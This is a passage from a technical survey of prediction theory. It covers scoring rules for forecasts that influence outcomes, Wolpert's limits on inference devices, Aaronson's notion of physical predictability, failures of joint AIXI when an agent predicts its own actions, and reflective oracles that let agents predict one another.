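**Scoring by results.** The forecaster can receive a score equal to the manager's own benefit, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Honest forecasts then average 0.5 and the false ones 0.25. But any forecast that ranks A above B gets the same average score, so the numbers may be wrong. A small bonus for accuracy can address this, scaled so that it never exceeds the difference in benefit between two plans. This method requires knowing the manager's goals and a lower limit on that difference. It also leaves the forecast for the rejected plan untested.

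**Subtracting the unpredictability.** If the same forecast applies to n cases and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty for a forecast p can be

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

If six of ten patients recover after a forecast of 40%, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.027 = 0.013. On average this penalty equals the squared distance between the forecast and the actual probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable. In the table for f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the penalty would include only the inaccuracy column, making 0.5 the best forecast. The method needs at least two outcomes for each response, so it suits forecasts about patients better than a forecast of a single election. It also needs a correct forecast to exist.

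**Weighting by probability.** In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed dividing the forecaster's score by the probability with which the manager chose the plan. If the manager picks the favoured plan 90% of the time and the other 10%, the forecasts for both plans count equally on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. But the manager has to use the apparently worse plan one time in ten, which lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47.5%.

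Conditioning also simplifies refitting. Boeken and colleagues show that if the outcome depends on the forecast only through the response, and every response sometimes occurs, a single refit gives a correct and stable forecast. The forecast is also optimal if the loss measures only inaccuracy.

### What remains untested

Research on performative prediction is still mostly theoretical, although Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how a real population responded to a range of different models. Most experiments start from fixed real data, such as credit records, and add an invented reaction. Stability is easy to check by refitting the deployed model and seeing whether it changes. Confirming that a model is optimal is harder, because it requires knowing how people would react to every alternative.

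Refitting can also take a long time, because the function f describes the world after everyone has finished reacting. That may take hours for drivers following a traffic forecast but years for people applying for loans. If borrowers needed three years to adjust to each new model, the ten refits in the earlier example would take thirty years.

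## Wolpert's limits on any device inside the universe it predicts

In the models so far, a predictor fails because the environment inverts its output, takes longer to run than the time the predictor has, or reacts to its forecasts. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits only from the fact that a predictor is part of the universe it predicts. Its model contains only the set of possible histories of the universe, with no programs, time bound or rule for how the world reacts.

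### Devices as pairs of functions

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. The actual history u fixes the value of every physical quantity, so Wolpert treats each quantity as a function on U. Tomorrow's weather is one such function, and the state of a computer at ten o'clock is another. An inference device is a pair of them:

- The setup X(u) is how someone has configured the device, including its data and the question it has to answer.
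- The conclusion Y(u) is "yes" or "no", and each of the two occurs in at least one history.

A device weakly infers a quantity Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in all histories with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

To infer whether tomorrow will be rainy or dry, a device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it rain?" and another that does the same for "Will it be dry?" The device in this universe of four histories has both.

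| History | Setup (question) | Weather | Conclusion | Correct answer to "Is the conclusion 'no'?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it rain? | rain | yes | no |
| b | Will it rain? | dry | no | yes |
| c | Will it be dry? | dry | yes | no |
| d | Will it be dry? | rain | no | yes |

A device cannot infer its own conclusion. In every row, the last column is the opposite of the conclusion, so to answer "Is the conclusion 'no'?" correctly, the device would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no". Adding more histories or setups would not help, so every device fails to infer at least one quantity.

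Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, uses this result against Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present positions of all things and the forces on them. Suppose the laws are deterministic and never lead from two different states to the same one. A device receives a yes-or-no question at ten o'clock and answers it at eleven. Every possible state of the universe at noon then follows either from a "yes" at eleven or from a "no". If the question is "Will the state at noon be one that follows from a 'no'?", the device is wrong whichever answer it gives. It would fail even if it had extra information or its program contained the correct answer.

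Weak inference requires very little. The device need not represent which question it is answering, and its answer counts even if it is right by accident. For example, it can infer the colour of the sky without ever naming it if, for each colour, it has a setup that occurs only when the sky is some other colour and that leads it to conclude "no". The limits therefore also apply to any stricter definition of prediction that includes weak inference. They apply to observation and memory too, because the definition does not specify the order of events.

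### Two devices that infer each other

Suppose a second device, B, concludes "yes" if it rains and "no" if it is dry. The device in the table, A, infers B's conclusion. Their conclusions agree whenever A's question is about rain and differ whenever it is about dry weather. To infer A, B needs one setup under which the conclusions always agree and another under which they always differ. If each setup of B can occur together with either of A's questions, B has neither of the setups it needs and cannot infer A.

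Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, and proves that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. If distinguishable devices A and B did infer each other, A would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is B's conclusion 'yes'?", which makes their conclusions agree. B would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is A's conclusion 'no'?", which makes their conclusions differ. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the conclusions would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible.

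The theorem fails without this condition. If B's setup always matches A's, the devices in the example do infer each other. Three devices can infer one another in a circle even when any two of their setups are free. Suppose each device must answer either whether the next one's conclusion is "yes" or whether it is "no", and the laws of physics allow only an even number of "no" questions at a time. The conclusion then flips an even number of times around the circle, so all three devices can be right. If all three setups are free, an odd number of "no" questions is possible, and in that case the devices cannot all be right.

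### Strong inference and inference complexity

A computer that simulates another can work out what the other would output for any input. Wolpert's counterpart to simulation is strong inference. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup of device 2 and both questions about its conclusion, device 1 has a setup that forces device 2 into that setup and guarantees a correct answer. For example, someone testing whether one weather program reproduces another would choose the data for both, and this choice counts as part of device 1's setup. A device that strongly infers another also infers everything the other infers.

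No two devices strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose device 1 strongly infers device 2, and device 2 has a setup s that guarantees a correct answer to "Is device 1's conclusion 'no'?". Device 1 could then force device 2 into s and, in the same history, correctly answer "Is device 2's conclusion 'yes'?". The two conclusions would again have to both agree and differ, so a device cannot even weakly infer another device that strongly infers it.

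Wolpert's summary is that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, but his precise result is about universal devices. A universal device strongly infers every other device on a given list and weakly infers every quantity on it. A list can have at most one universal device, although many devices may strongly infer some other device. A list that includes every quantity has no universal device, because no device infers its own conclusion.

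To strongly infer device 2, device 1 needs two setups for each of device 2's setups, one per question. A device with finitely many setups therefore cannot strongly infer a copy of itself. Wolpert counts the same computer at a later time as a copy, so a universal device would need infinitely many setups and could be universal at only one moment.

A similar count applies to devices that keep track of the question they are answering. A device with k possible questions has 2k combinations of question and answer, so another device needs at least 2k questions to cover each combination. Two finite devices cannot each have at least twice as many questions as the other, so at least one cannot pose some questions about the other, let alone answer them.

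Wolpert uses the setups to define a counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity. Give the histories weights that add up to 1, and let the size of a setup be minus the logarithm of the total weight of the histories in which it occurs. The inference complexity of Γ for a device D that infers it is

C(Γ; D) = Σ min size(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values γ, and each minimum is over the setups x that guarantee a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". If the four histories in the table have equal weight, each setup has a size of 1 bit, and the inference complexity of the weather is 2 bits. If the question about dry weather occurred in only 1/64 of the histories by weight, the total would be about 6.02 bits.

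If device 1 strongly infers device 2, the complexity of Γ for device 1 exceeds that for device 2 by at most the number of values of Γ times a quantity that depends only on the two devices and the weights. Similarly, changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by a bounded amount. Wolpert sees an advantage in that a universal device would be unique, which would remove the arbitrary choice of machine. But the weights would still need choosing, and there may be no universal device.

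### What the limits depend on

The proofs do not depend on computation, chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. They hold even for devices that can solve uncomputable problems and for universes with only finitely many states. They require guaranteed correctness, so a device that is right in all but one history with a given setup does not count. They also require every conclusion to be "yes" or "no". A device that could stay silent about its own conclusion would avoid being wrong but leave the question unanswered. The theorem on pairs of devices also requires that neither device's setup restrict the other's.

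These conditions still allow useful prediction. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits often do not matter, because people want to predict particular quantities, and for any one quantity, there could be a device that infers it. If one device infers another that is distinguishable from it, and their conclusions are not equivalent, the theorems establish only that the inferred device fails to infer at least three yes-or-no quantities. They do not imply that these quantities include anything people want to know.

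The theorems do not imply that a complete set of unified laws is out of reach. The set U already contains everything that the laws allow, and a device may have a complete description of those laws and still be unable to answer one question about its own conclusion. Scientific American reported that the physicist Philippe Binder went further than the theorems support, suggesting that researchers seeking unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything".

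*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory version for predictors with a fixed deadline. A single photon enters an interferometer, where a phase setting of 0 or π decides which of two detectors clicks. A controller gives the predictor a full description of the experiment, including the controller itself, waits for the forecast, and then picks the phase that makes the other detector click. This implements the diagonal argument, but the contradiction does not depend on quantum mechanics. If the predictor runs in polynomial time, the size and running time of the whole experiment are also polynomial.

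The obstacle to predicting the detector arises only if the forecast reaches the phase setting within the same run. Wani and colleagues therefore suggest building controllers that block this path, though this makes the controllers somewhat less flexible. The controller may still log the description or use it to configure later runs. Blocking the path removes this obstacle but not Wolpert's first limit, because no design can separate a device's conclusion from itself.

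### When probabilities replace guarantees

Wolpert also assigns probabilities to the histories and scores how well one device infers another. A device that is right with probability p on a question scores 2p − 1, so always being right scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The device's accuracy is its average score over the questions, using the best setup for each.

The limit on pairs of devices then almost disappears. Suppose two devices are each asked either whether the other's conclusion is "yes" or whether it is "no". With one choice of numbers in an example of Wolpert's, both are asked the "yes" question 94% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 2% of the time. When the questions match, both devices are right. When they differ, only one can be right, and in this example it is the one asked the "no" question. Each device is right 97.9% of the time on the "yes" question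 and always right on the "no" question, which gives an accuracy of 0.979. The setups are distinguishable, but the combinations that cause a contradiction are rare.

If separate fair coin flips determine the two questions, the contradictory combinations occur half the time. Wolpert proves that the product of the two accuracies then cannot exceed 1/4. Under the same rule for conflicts, each device is always right on the "no" question and right half the time on the "yes" question. Both accuracies are 1/2, so their product equals this bound.

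The first limit is just as strict when probabilities are introduced. A device is always right about whether its own conclusion is "yes" and always wrong about whether it is "no", so its accuracy on itself is exactly 0. Strong inference, however, becomes much less useful. Wolpert constructs a device that infers a quantity with an accuracy close to 1 and a second device that strongly infers the first but has an accuracy of 0 on the same quantity. The second device fails because it is set up to imitate the first only in the rare histories where the first does no better than guessing.

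### Aaronson's predictor and physical access

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that neither self-reference nor limited computing power can rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob, much as a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Bob could defy the prediction if he heard it, but Alice can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he acts. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem on pairs of devices, which rules out only guaranteed inference in both directions.

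Aaronson thinks the real question is whether Alice can physically obtain the information she needs about Bob. He defines a predictor P that starts with only the information that a system S belongs to some class, such as human beings. Until time t, P observes what S does and receives a copy of the inputs to S, such as the signals from a person's eyes and ears. P may also interact with S in permitted ways. Someone has to specify these, because otherwise P could shoot a human subject and correctly predict that the subject will lie still.

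At time t, P outputs a rule that turns any future inputs into a probability distribution E over the future behaviour of S. Let D be the distribution that someone who knew the exact physical state of S and its surroundings would give. P is a (t, ε, δ)-predictor if, for every S in the class and with probability at least 1 − δ over random inputs,

½ Σ |E(b) − D(b)| < ε,

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours b. If a person will choose the left button with probability 60%, and P says 62%, the distance is 0.02. A forecast of 50% every day, which can be perfectly calibrated, fails this test unless the true probabilities are close to 50%.

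Aaronson calls a class mechanistic if, for every positive ε and δ, some predictor succeeds after some finite time, and free otherwise. Digital computers are mechanistic if P may read their memory. Radioactive atoms are also mechanistic, because P only has to get the probabilities right. Whether people are mechanistic is an open question. Aaronson wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next with about 70% accuracy, but the definition requires arbitrarily small errors. If human decisions depend on microscopic quantum states that the brain amplifies, P might never reach that standard, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

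The definition avoids the self-defeating forecast by assuming that neither S nor P can control the inputs, so P does not have to succeed when it tells S the forecast. The definition also allows P's rule to take arbitrarily long to evaluate, and Aaronson acknowledges that P might first have to watch a person for 10^100 years. A class can therefore be mechanistic even if no predictor that could be built would finish a forecast in time.

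## A universal agent that predicts its own actions along with the world

An agent partly controls its own inputs, because its actions affect what it observes. In Aaronson's setting, neither the predictor nor the system it watches controls the system's inputs. The standard model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens when such an agent predicts its own actions by the same method it uses to predict everything else.

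### AIXI

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) to each series of percepts. The double bar marks the actions as outside inputs, to which ν assigns no probability. AIXI averages over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with more weight on the simpler ones:

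ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ).

It uses this mixture to plan. If h is the history so far and r(e) is the reward in percept e, the value of h is

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (r(e) + V(h, a, e)),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts and V is zero after the last step. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum. The formula needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that reveals something useful leads to higher values later. AIXI is optimal in a specific sense, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains: no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

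AIXI is dualistic because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Its hypotheses also exclude any environment that contains another AIXI agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this is because a program can approximate ξ from below but not AIXI's behaviour.

### Predicting the environment, the agent or both

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three tasks: predicting observations given the actions, actions given the observations, and both together. For each task, they define the smallest model that predicts as well as one that uses the full history. Histories that lead to the same predictions share a state, so the number of states measures how much memory a predictor needs.

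In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and action 1 holds it as it is. After either action, the agent sees the bit with a fixed chance of error. The agent resets the bit and then holds it once. If it now sees a 1, it holds the bit a second time. Then it starts again.

| Task | States needed |
|---|---|
| Predict observations for every possible series of actions | infinitely many |
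| Predict actions for every possible series of observations | 3 |
| Predict actions and observations together | 5 |

Suppose the chance of error is 20%. If the agent kept holding the bit and seeing 1s, the probability that the bit is 1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and so on. A model that has to cover a thousand holds in a row must represent each of these values separately. But this agent never holds the bit more than twice in a row, so only five situations arise. It is about to reset, about to hold for the first time after seeing a 0 or a 1, or about to hold for the second time after seeing either a 0 then a 1 or two 1s.

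In general, none of the three models can be derived from the others. However, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines the environment model for the actions the agent might take. This restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model, an extra state that covers all actions the agent never takes. In the example, the restricted model has six states.

The joint model cannot predict what would follow an action to which it assigns probability zero. An agent that plans with this model needs forecasts for all its options, so Meulemans and colleagues require the model to give every history a positive probability. The Solomonoff mixture meets this requirement.

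### Actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff mixture M to the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program generated both the actions and the percepts. It predicts each percept using M(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) and plans with these predictions as AIXI does with ξ.

The actions now affect the weights of the hypotheses. After the history h and the action a, hypothesis ν has the weight

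2^(−K(ν)) · ν(h, a) / M(h, a),

so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's own actions a high probability. In AIXI, only the percepts change the weights.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with equal initial weights. Under the first, each action and each percept is 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, that probability is 0.1.

| | If the action is 1 | If the action is 0 |
|---|---|---|
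| Joint AIXI's weight for the first hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Joint AIXI's probability that the percept is 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| AIXI's probability that the percept is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a percept of 1 brings a reward, joint AIXI chooses action 1, although under both hypotheses the action has no effect on the percept. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, whereas causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential approach for agents that may meet copies of themselves, since one copy's choice is evidence about the other's.

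The difference between the two agents comes entirely from hypotheses in which one program produces both the actions and the percepts. If each hypothesis instead paired an agent program with a separate environment program and multiplied their weights, the actions would change only the weights of the agent programs, and the mixture over environments would match AIXI's up to a constant factor.

### An environment that copies each action

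Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture on a simple environment. Actions and rewards are 0 or 1, there are no observations, and each reward equals the action before it. One possible history is 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0.

AIXI's mixture ξ learns this rule whatever the actions are, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), ξ's log loss on the rewards never exceeds 20 bits.

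The joint mixture has no such bound, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions. For example, the hypothesis "toss a fair coin for each action, then copy it as the reward" always predicts the rewards correctly but loses one bit per action. Dominance over this hypothesis guarantees only that M's combined loss after n steps is at most n bits plus a constant. If M loses far less than n bits on the actions, it could still lose many bits on the rewards.

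*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that M can fail (Theorem 6). The paper constructs a sequence in which every even bit equals the bit before it, but M's probability for the even bits does not converge to 1. Because some programs stop printing, M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit.

The proof starts by finding a string z after which M gives almost all the probability to the sequence ending. The procedure takes a number n, starts with z empty and approximates M from below. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n), it adds the other bit to z. Each addition rules out a branch with probability greater than 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n additions. After the last one, each one-bit continuation of z has a probability of at most 2^(−n). But z itself is much more probable,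 because a program containing only these instructions and n can output it, and describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits. If n = 30, then, ignoring constants, z has a probability of about 2^(−10) and its two continuations have at most 2^(−29) together, so the probability that anything follows z is at most about 1 in 500,000.

Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind into an infinite sequence. At infinitely many points in the sequence, M assigns probability close to 1 to the sequence ending there. The bits of this sequence become the actions, and each bit is repeated as the reward. At infinitely many steps, M then assigns more than some fixed probability to the history ending between an action and its reward. The action sequence cannot be computable, because M's total error on a computable history is finite.

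Theorem 7 shows that, for some action sequence, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the whole series of copied rewards tends to zero. If M gives the correct reward a probability of at most 0.9 at infinitely many steps, the product of the probabilities tends to zero, while AIXI's mixture assigns the whole series a probability above 2^(−20). The joint mixture's forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's (Theorem 8). Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's forecasts do not dominate the joint mixture's either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

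They also describe a compromise that dominates both. It extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and then averages these environments, so only the percepts change the weights. In the example with two hypotheses, it assigns probability 0.5 to the first percept being 1, whichever action the agent takes.

### What normalizing repairs

Dividing each forecast by the sum of the probabilities for 0 and 1 removes the missing probability. For example, if M gives the right bit probability 0.3 and the wrong bit 0.001, the normalized forecast for the right bit is 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, in which case an agent that normalizes its forecasts assumes that it will survive.

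Lattimore and colleagues also show in Theorem 10 that the normalized mixture learns every computable rule that fixes some of the bits, whatever the other bits are. They prove this by comparing M with m(x), the probability that a random program prints exactly x and halts.

1. Since the rule is computable, one can modify any program that breaks it so that the program halts at the first violation. M's probability for a string that ends in a violation is therefore at most a constant times m's.
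2. m gives the string with the wrong last bit about the same probability as the string with the right one, up to a constant factor, because one program is easy to turn into the other.
3. Along every infinite sequence, m becomes negligible compared with M.

Together, these steps imply that the wrong bit's share of the probability tends to zero.

The third step relied on an unpublished lemma. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of it, but their own work supplies the missing proof. They prove that the sum of (m/M)^γ along any sequence is finite for every γ above 1, so m/M must tend to zero.

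Theorem 11 applies the result to agents. In every computable deterministic environment, the probability that the normalized joint mixture assigns to the actual percept tends to 1, whatever the agent does, as long as the environment keeps responding. The normalized forecasts are no harder to compute than the original ones, since both are limit computable.

Even after normalizing, joint AIXI does not match AIXI. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the errors on copied bits can still add up to infinity, even though they tend to zero. For some sequences, the total after N bits keeps reaching the order of log N / log log N, which is about 5 for a million bits if we ignore constants. An infinite total error drives the product of the probabilities to zero, so the normalized forecasts do not dominate AIXI's either.

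| Forecasts in the copying environment, for the worst actions | Error at each step | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's mixture | tends to 0 | at most about 0.69 per bit of the rule's program |
| Joint mixture | may not tend to 0 | can be infinite |
| Joint mixture, normalized | tends to 0 | can be infinite |

This newer result also better supports Theorems 7 and 8. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that Theorem 6 holds only for some versions of the Solomonoff mixture, which can differ by a constant factor. Their theorem covers all versions, and M's original forecasts are never higher than the normalized ones, so the product tends to zero for every version.

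By contrast, the squared errors always have a finite sum, so the normalized forecast can be off by more than 1% only a finite number of times. The known bound on that sum is very large because it roughly quadruples with every extra bit in the program for the rule.

### Chance, and the agent's own choices

All these positive results concern deterministic rules. Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the normalized mixture learns a rule that involves chance, such as a reward that copies the action 90% of the time. Their proof does not extend to this case, because no single bit violates such a rule. Wyeth and Hutter think the mixture is unlikely to learn such rules. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a variant whose hypotheses can query an oracle about each other does learn them, but the question remains open for the ordinary mixture.

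It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them because joint AIXI's planning is outside its own hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about how well it predicts its own actions.

Assuming an adversary may be too pessimistic. In the copying environment, an agent that settles on the best action produces an endless series of 1s, which M learns quickly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also note that the sequences with infinite total error have probability zero under every computable distribution. In the copying environment, an agent whose choices come from a program, even one that tosses coins, therefore almost surely avoids these sequences. Joint AIXI may have some incentive to avoid them if its mixture is not normalized, since a history that ends brings no further rewards. But its choices do not come from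 a program, so these arguments do not prove that it avoids them.

### Whether dualism is the problem

Critics often say that AIXI fails as a model of a real agent because it is not embedded. Wyeth and Hutter observe that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that applying the Solomonoff mixture to actions and percepts together would fail too. Their theorems show that it does fail, but in a narrower way than the critics had in mind. In the copying environment, the dualistic agent has the better guarantee because it does not try to explain its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter see the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI as justifying Hutter's original decision to use a separate mixture for environments.

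Planning makes both AIXI and Joint AIXI harder to compute than any hypothesis they consider. AIXI lacks a grain of truth only when its environment contains something as hard to compute as itself, but Joint AIXI always lacks one because it also predicts its own actions. Removing the dualism therefore does not help unless the hypotheses also become powerful enough to describe the agent. Reflective AIXI meets this condition by giving the agent and its hypotheses the same oracle. A similar construction works for Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment.

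Joint AIXI is also embedded only according to its own hypotheses. They treat its actions as output of the program that generates its percepts, but the actions are actually chosen by a planner with unlimited computing time that sits outside the environment. Nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite that planner, so the theorems do not address how an agent should reason about changes to its own hardware. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence allows such changes, because its agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

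## Reflective oracles and agents that can predict each other

Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth because its planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its prior. Two reasoners predicting each other face the same difficulty, since each needs a hypothesis that correctly describes the other, including the second's beliefs about the first.

### Why mutual prediction seems impossible

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (*Reflective Oracles*, 2015) use the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Even if both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and each other's source code, they cannot both predict correctly, because the losing player would always do better by switching.

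A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A machine with one could predict ordinary programs, but not other machines that use the same oracle.

Game theory resolves matching pennies with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But it treats the players as separate from the rest of the world, so it does not explain how two programs that are part of the world could come to behave this way.

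In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed an explanation based on learning. Their players repeat a game, know their own payoffs and see all past moves. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays the strategy that is best given its beliefs. If every prior has a grain of truth, the players' forecasts become accurate, and their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

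Priors that meet the condition are hard to find. One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples uses a class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates up to some round and defects from then on, or defects earlier if anyone else has. If a player expects the other to start defecting in round 20, the best reply is to start one round earlier, which is also a strategy in the class. The condition holds, but only for a very narrow range of strategies in a single known game. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive weight.

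Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work either. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the list of strategies player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's own best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it there may change player 1's best strategy again. The solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

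Two well-known results suggested that no interesting class of this kind exists. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize both. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies meets all four of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
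- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which each payoff includes a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. With the random amounts included, such a tie has probability zero. Players who do not randomize either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict.

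### An oracle that may toss a coin

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
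- If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

The oracle makes a fresh random draw each time, even when a program repeats a question.

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

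If the program asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "this sentence's price is below 0.3" also approaches 0.3, but that sentence is either true or false each day, whereas the program's output is random.

A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability by repeatedly halving an interval. It first queries 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. After twenty queries, the interval is about one millionth wide. If a query hits the exact probability, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves the probability at one end of the remaining interval. A program can therefore estimate the probability to any desired precision but can never confirm that it equals exactly 1/2, and this limit blocks the diagonal argument.

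Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without any output. The oracle treats it as if it output 1 with some fixed probability q between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 the rest of the time. This turns every program into a complete predictor, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one.

### Why such oracles exist

The existence proof relies on a fixed point. For the program that does the opposite, each candidate value of x makes the program output 1 with probability 1 − x, which determines the values the rules permit. If x is below 1/2, the only permitted value is 1. If x is above 1/2, the only permitted value is 0. If x is exactly 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If the oracle could not randomize, the permitted value would jump from 1 to 0 and there would be no fixed point.

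Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a logical inductor's prices exist, applies to continuous functions with a single value at each point. Kakutani's theorem extends it to rules that permit a set of values at each point, provided that each set is nonempty and convex, and that when points and their permitted values converge, the limiting value is permitted at the limiting point.

The full proof treats all programs at once. A candidate consists of a probability of "yes" for every question and an output probability for every program in every state it could be in. The rules for the answers are the ones above, and the rules for the output probabilities relate each state to the states that can come next. If a program is about to toss a fair coin, for example, its output probability must be the average of those for the two possible next states. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average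 is weighted by the probabilities of the oracle's answers. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some candidate satisfies its own rules.

An algorithm can approach such a candidate, although the proof does not construct one. Wyeth and colleagues describe a search based on earlier work by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. At stage k, the algorithm gives each of the first k questions a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It then runs the programs for k steps to check that their outputs do not contradict these probabilities. At the next stage, it may change each earlier probability by at most 2^(−k−1). If no choice passes the check, it returns to an earlier stage and tries different probabilities there.

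The search never runs out of options, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers always pass the check. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm returns to any given stage only finitely often. Every answer therefore converges, which makes the oracle limit computable, although the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached its final path.

Not every reflective oracle can be approached by an algorithm. If a program never finishes, an oracle may complete it in any way, so the oracle's answers about that program can encode any sequence, including one that no algorithm could approach.

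### How agents use the oracle to choose

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one question to choose between them. Let U(0) and U(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a certain program E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, where

P(E outputs 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

The agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these amounts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

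E simulates the world after each action, and that world may contain other agents of the same kind. The simulation doesn't loop forever, because each agent makes one query to the oracle and then halts.

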